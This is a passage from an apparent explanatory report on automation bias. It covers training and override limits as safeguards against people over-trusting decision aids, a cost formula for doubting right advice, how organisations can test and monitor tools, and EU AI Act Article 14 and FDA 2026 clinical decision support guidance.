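Safeguards can also change the user's situation. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback together made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Feedback is hard to provide at work, where the right answer may take years to emerge, but an employer can include some old cases with known outcomes in people's work.

Another approach is to let people experience failures in training. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of the students, it failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

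In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then failed to announce a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in training. It is much better to learn this in training if the first real failure could kill someone.

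The aid also gave one wrong diagnosis, and about three quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Practice with missed alarms had made them watch more closely for faults, but hadn't made them check diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more carefully, but didn't check the system more often while the aid reported no fault. Training therefore needs to include each kind of failure that users may face.

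Even careful checking didn't always prevent mistakes. One in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it. These percentages are rough because each group had about a dozen students. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, though the experiment suggests that they can reduce some of its effects.

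### Limits on overriding the tool

If users reject too much good advice, an employer could let them override a tool only when they can point to an obvious error, such as test results from the wrong patient. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A user who can override it freely corrects 40 of its wrong answers but replaces 100 right answers with wrong ones, so she is right in 840 cases. Under the stricter rule, she corrects only 16 wrong answers but replaces only two right ones with wrong ones, so she is right in 914.

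Such a limit suits people who are less accurate than the tool. If the user is right in 95% of cases on her own, the stricter rule leaves her worse off than having no tool. The same could happen to a judge who, like the one in the bail experiment, is more accurate than the risk score. The limit also worsens the problem Woods described in 1985, because users remain responsible for decisions they have little power to change.

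### The cost of doubting right advice

A safeguard that makes people doubt wrong advice may make them doubt right advice too. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share e of cases. A safeguard raises accuracy by W points when the tool is wrong and lowers it by R points when the tool is right. On average it improves decisions only if

e × W > (1 − e) × R.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing people to think, rather than showing them the AI's suggestion at once, raised their accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by an estimated five points when the AI was right. Forcing would therefore raise average accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about 21% of cases. The AI was wrong in 25%, so forcing had almost no effect on the average. If the same effects held for a tool that was wrong in only 5% of cases, forcing would lower accuracy by about four points.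 Forcing might still be worthwhile with such a tool if following wrong advice did more than five times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

Berger and colleagues separate how willing people are to accept advice from how well they can tell right advice from wrong. A safeguard that changes only their willingness to accept advice leads them either to follow less wrong advice but reject more right advice, or the reverse. Only getting better at telling the two apart can reduce both mistakes, so a test of a safeguard should include both right and wrong advice, as Liu recommends.

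### Testing a tool before and after adoption

A safeguard's effects depend on the tool and its users, so an organisation should test the safeguard with its own tool and staff. It could randomly assign staff to work without the tool, with it, or with both the tool and the safeguard. Comparing the aided groups with the unaided one would show whether the tool helps, and comparing the two aided groups would show what the safeguard adds.

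Rare errors make such a test difficult. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a test with 2,000 aided decisions will include only about 100 with wrong advice, and the estimate of users' accuracy on those could be off by ten percentage points. The organisation can add more cases that the tool gets wrong, but it must then weight the results by how common such cases are at work. Suppose the tool raises accuracy by three points when it is right and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong. If half the advice in the test were wrong, accuracy would fall by an average of 13.5 points, but at the normal error rate it would rise by about 1.4 points. Some staff should also see the normal mix of cases, because those who see frequent errors might become unusually alert.

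The organisation should choose in advance which groups of users and cases to examine separately. In the British mammography experiment, the tool had no significant effect on average, but the strongest readers did worse with it on the hardest cancers. If a tool fails for one group, the organisation may be able to keep it for the others.

After adoption, the tool may get worse, the cases may change and users may lose skill. An organisation can monitor for these problems by hiding the advice in a random sample of cases until users have recorded their own answers. With 20 such cases a month and an unaided accuracy of about 80%, a year's results would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so a small sample will reveal only large changes. The organisation should also compare the results with accuracy before adoption, in case users have lost skill, and check some cases in which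 the tool raised no alert or the user accepted its advice.

### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit, medicine and the courts. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, and stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

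These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, as Bahner and colleagues' experiment showed with students who received only a warning. Article 14 doesn't require evidence that people decide at least as well with a system as without it.

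In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision aids don't count as devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency replaced the 2022 version of this guidance on 6 January. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January. The guidance interprets a binding law but isn't legally binding itself.

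Under FDA (2026) guidance, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings, so software that reads mammograms remains a device. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement rather than replace it. Its makers must also intend professionals to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation.

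The FDA also says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy could cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions as a device, and warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on recommendations, especially when time is short. Overall, the January revision lets companies sell more products without prior FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026).

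The condition about independent review depends on what a program's makers intend, so a program can meet it even if busy doctors seldom look at its reasons. The studies of explanations suggest that these reasons will do little to prevent over-reliance if checking them takes as long as making the diagnosis. A hospital that buys such a program would still have to find out for itself whether its doctors decide better with it.
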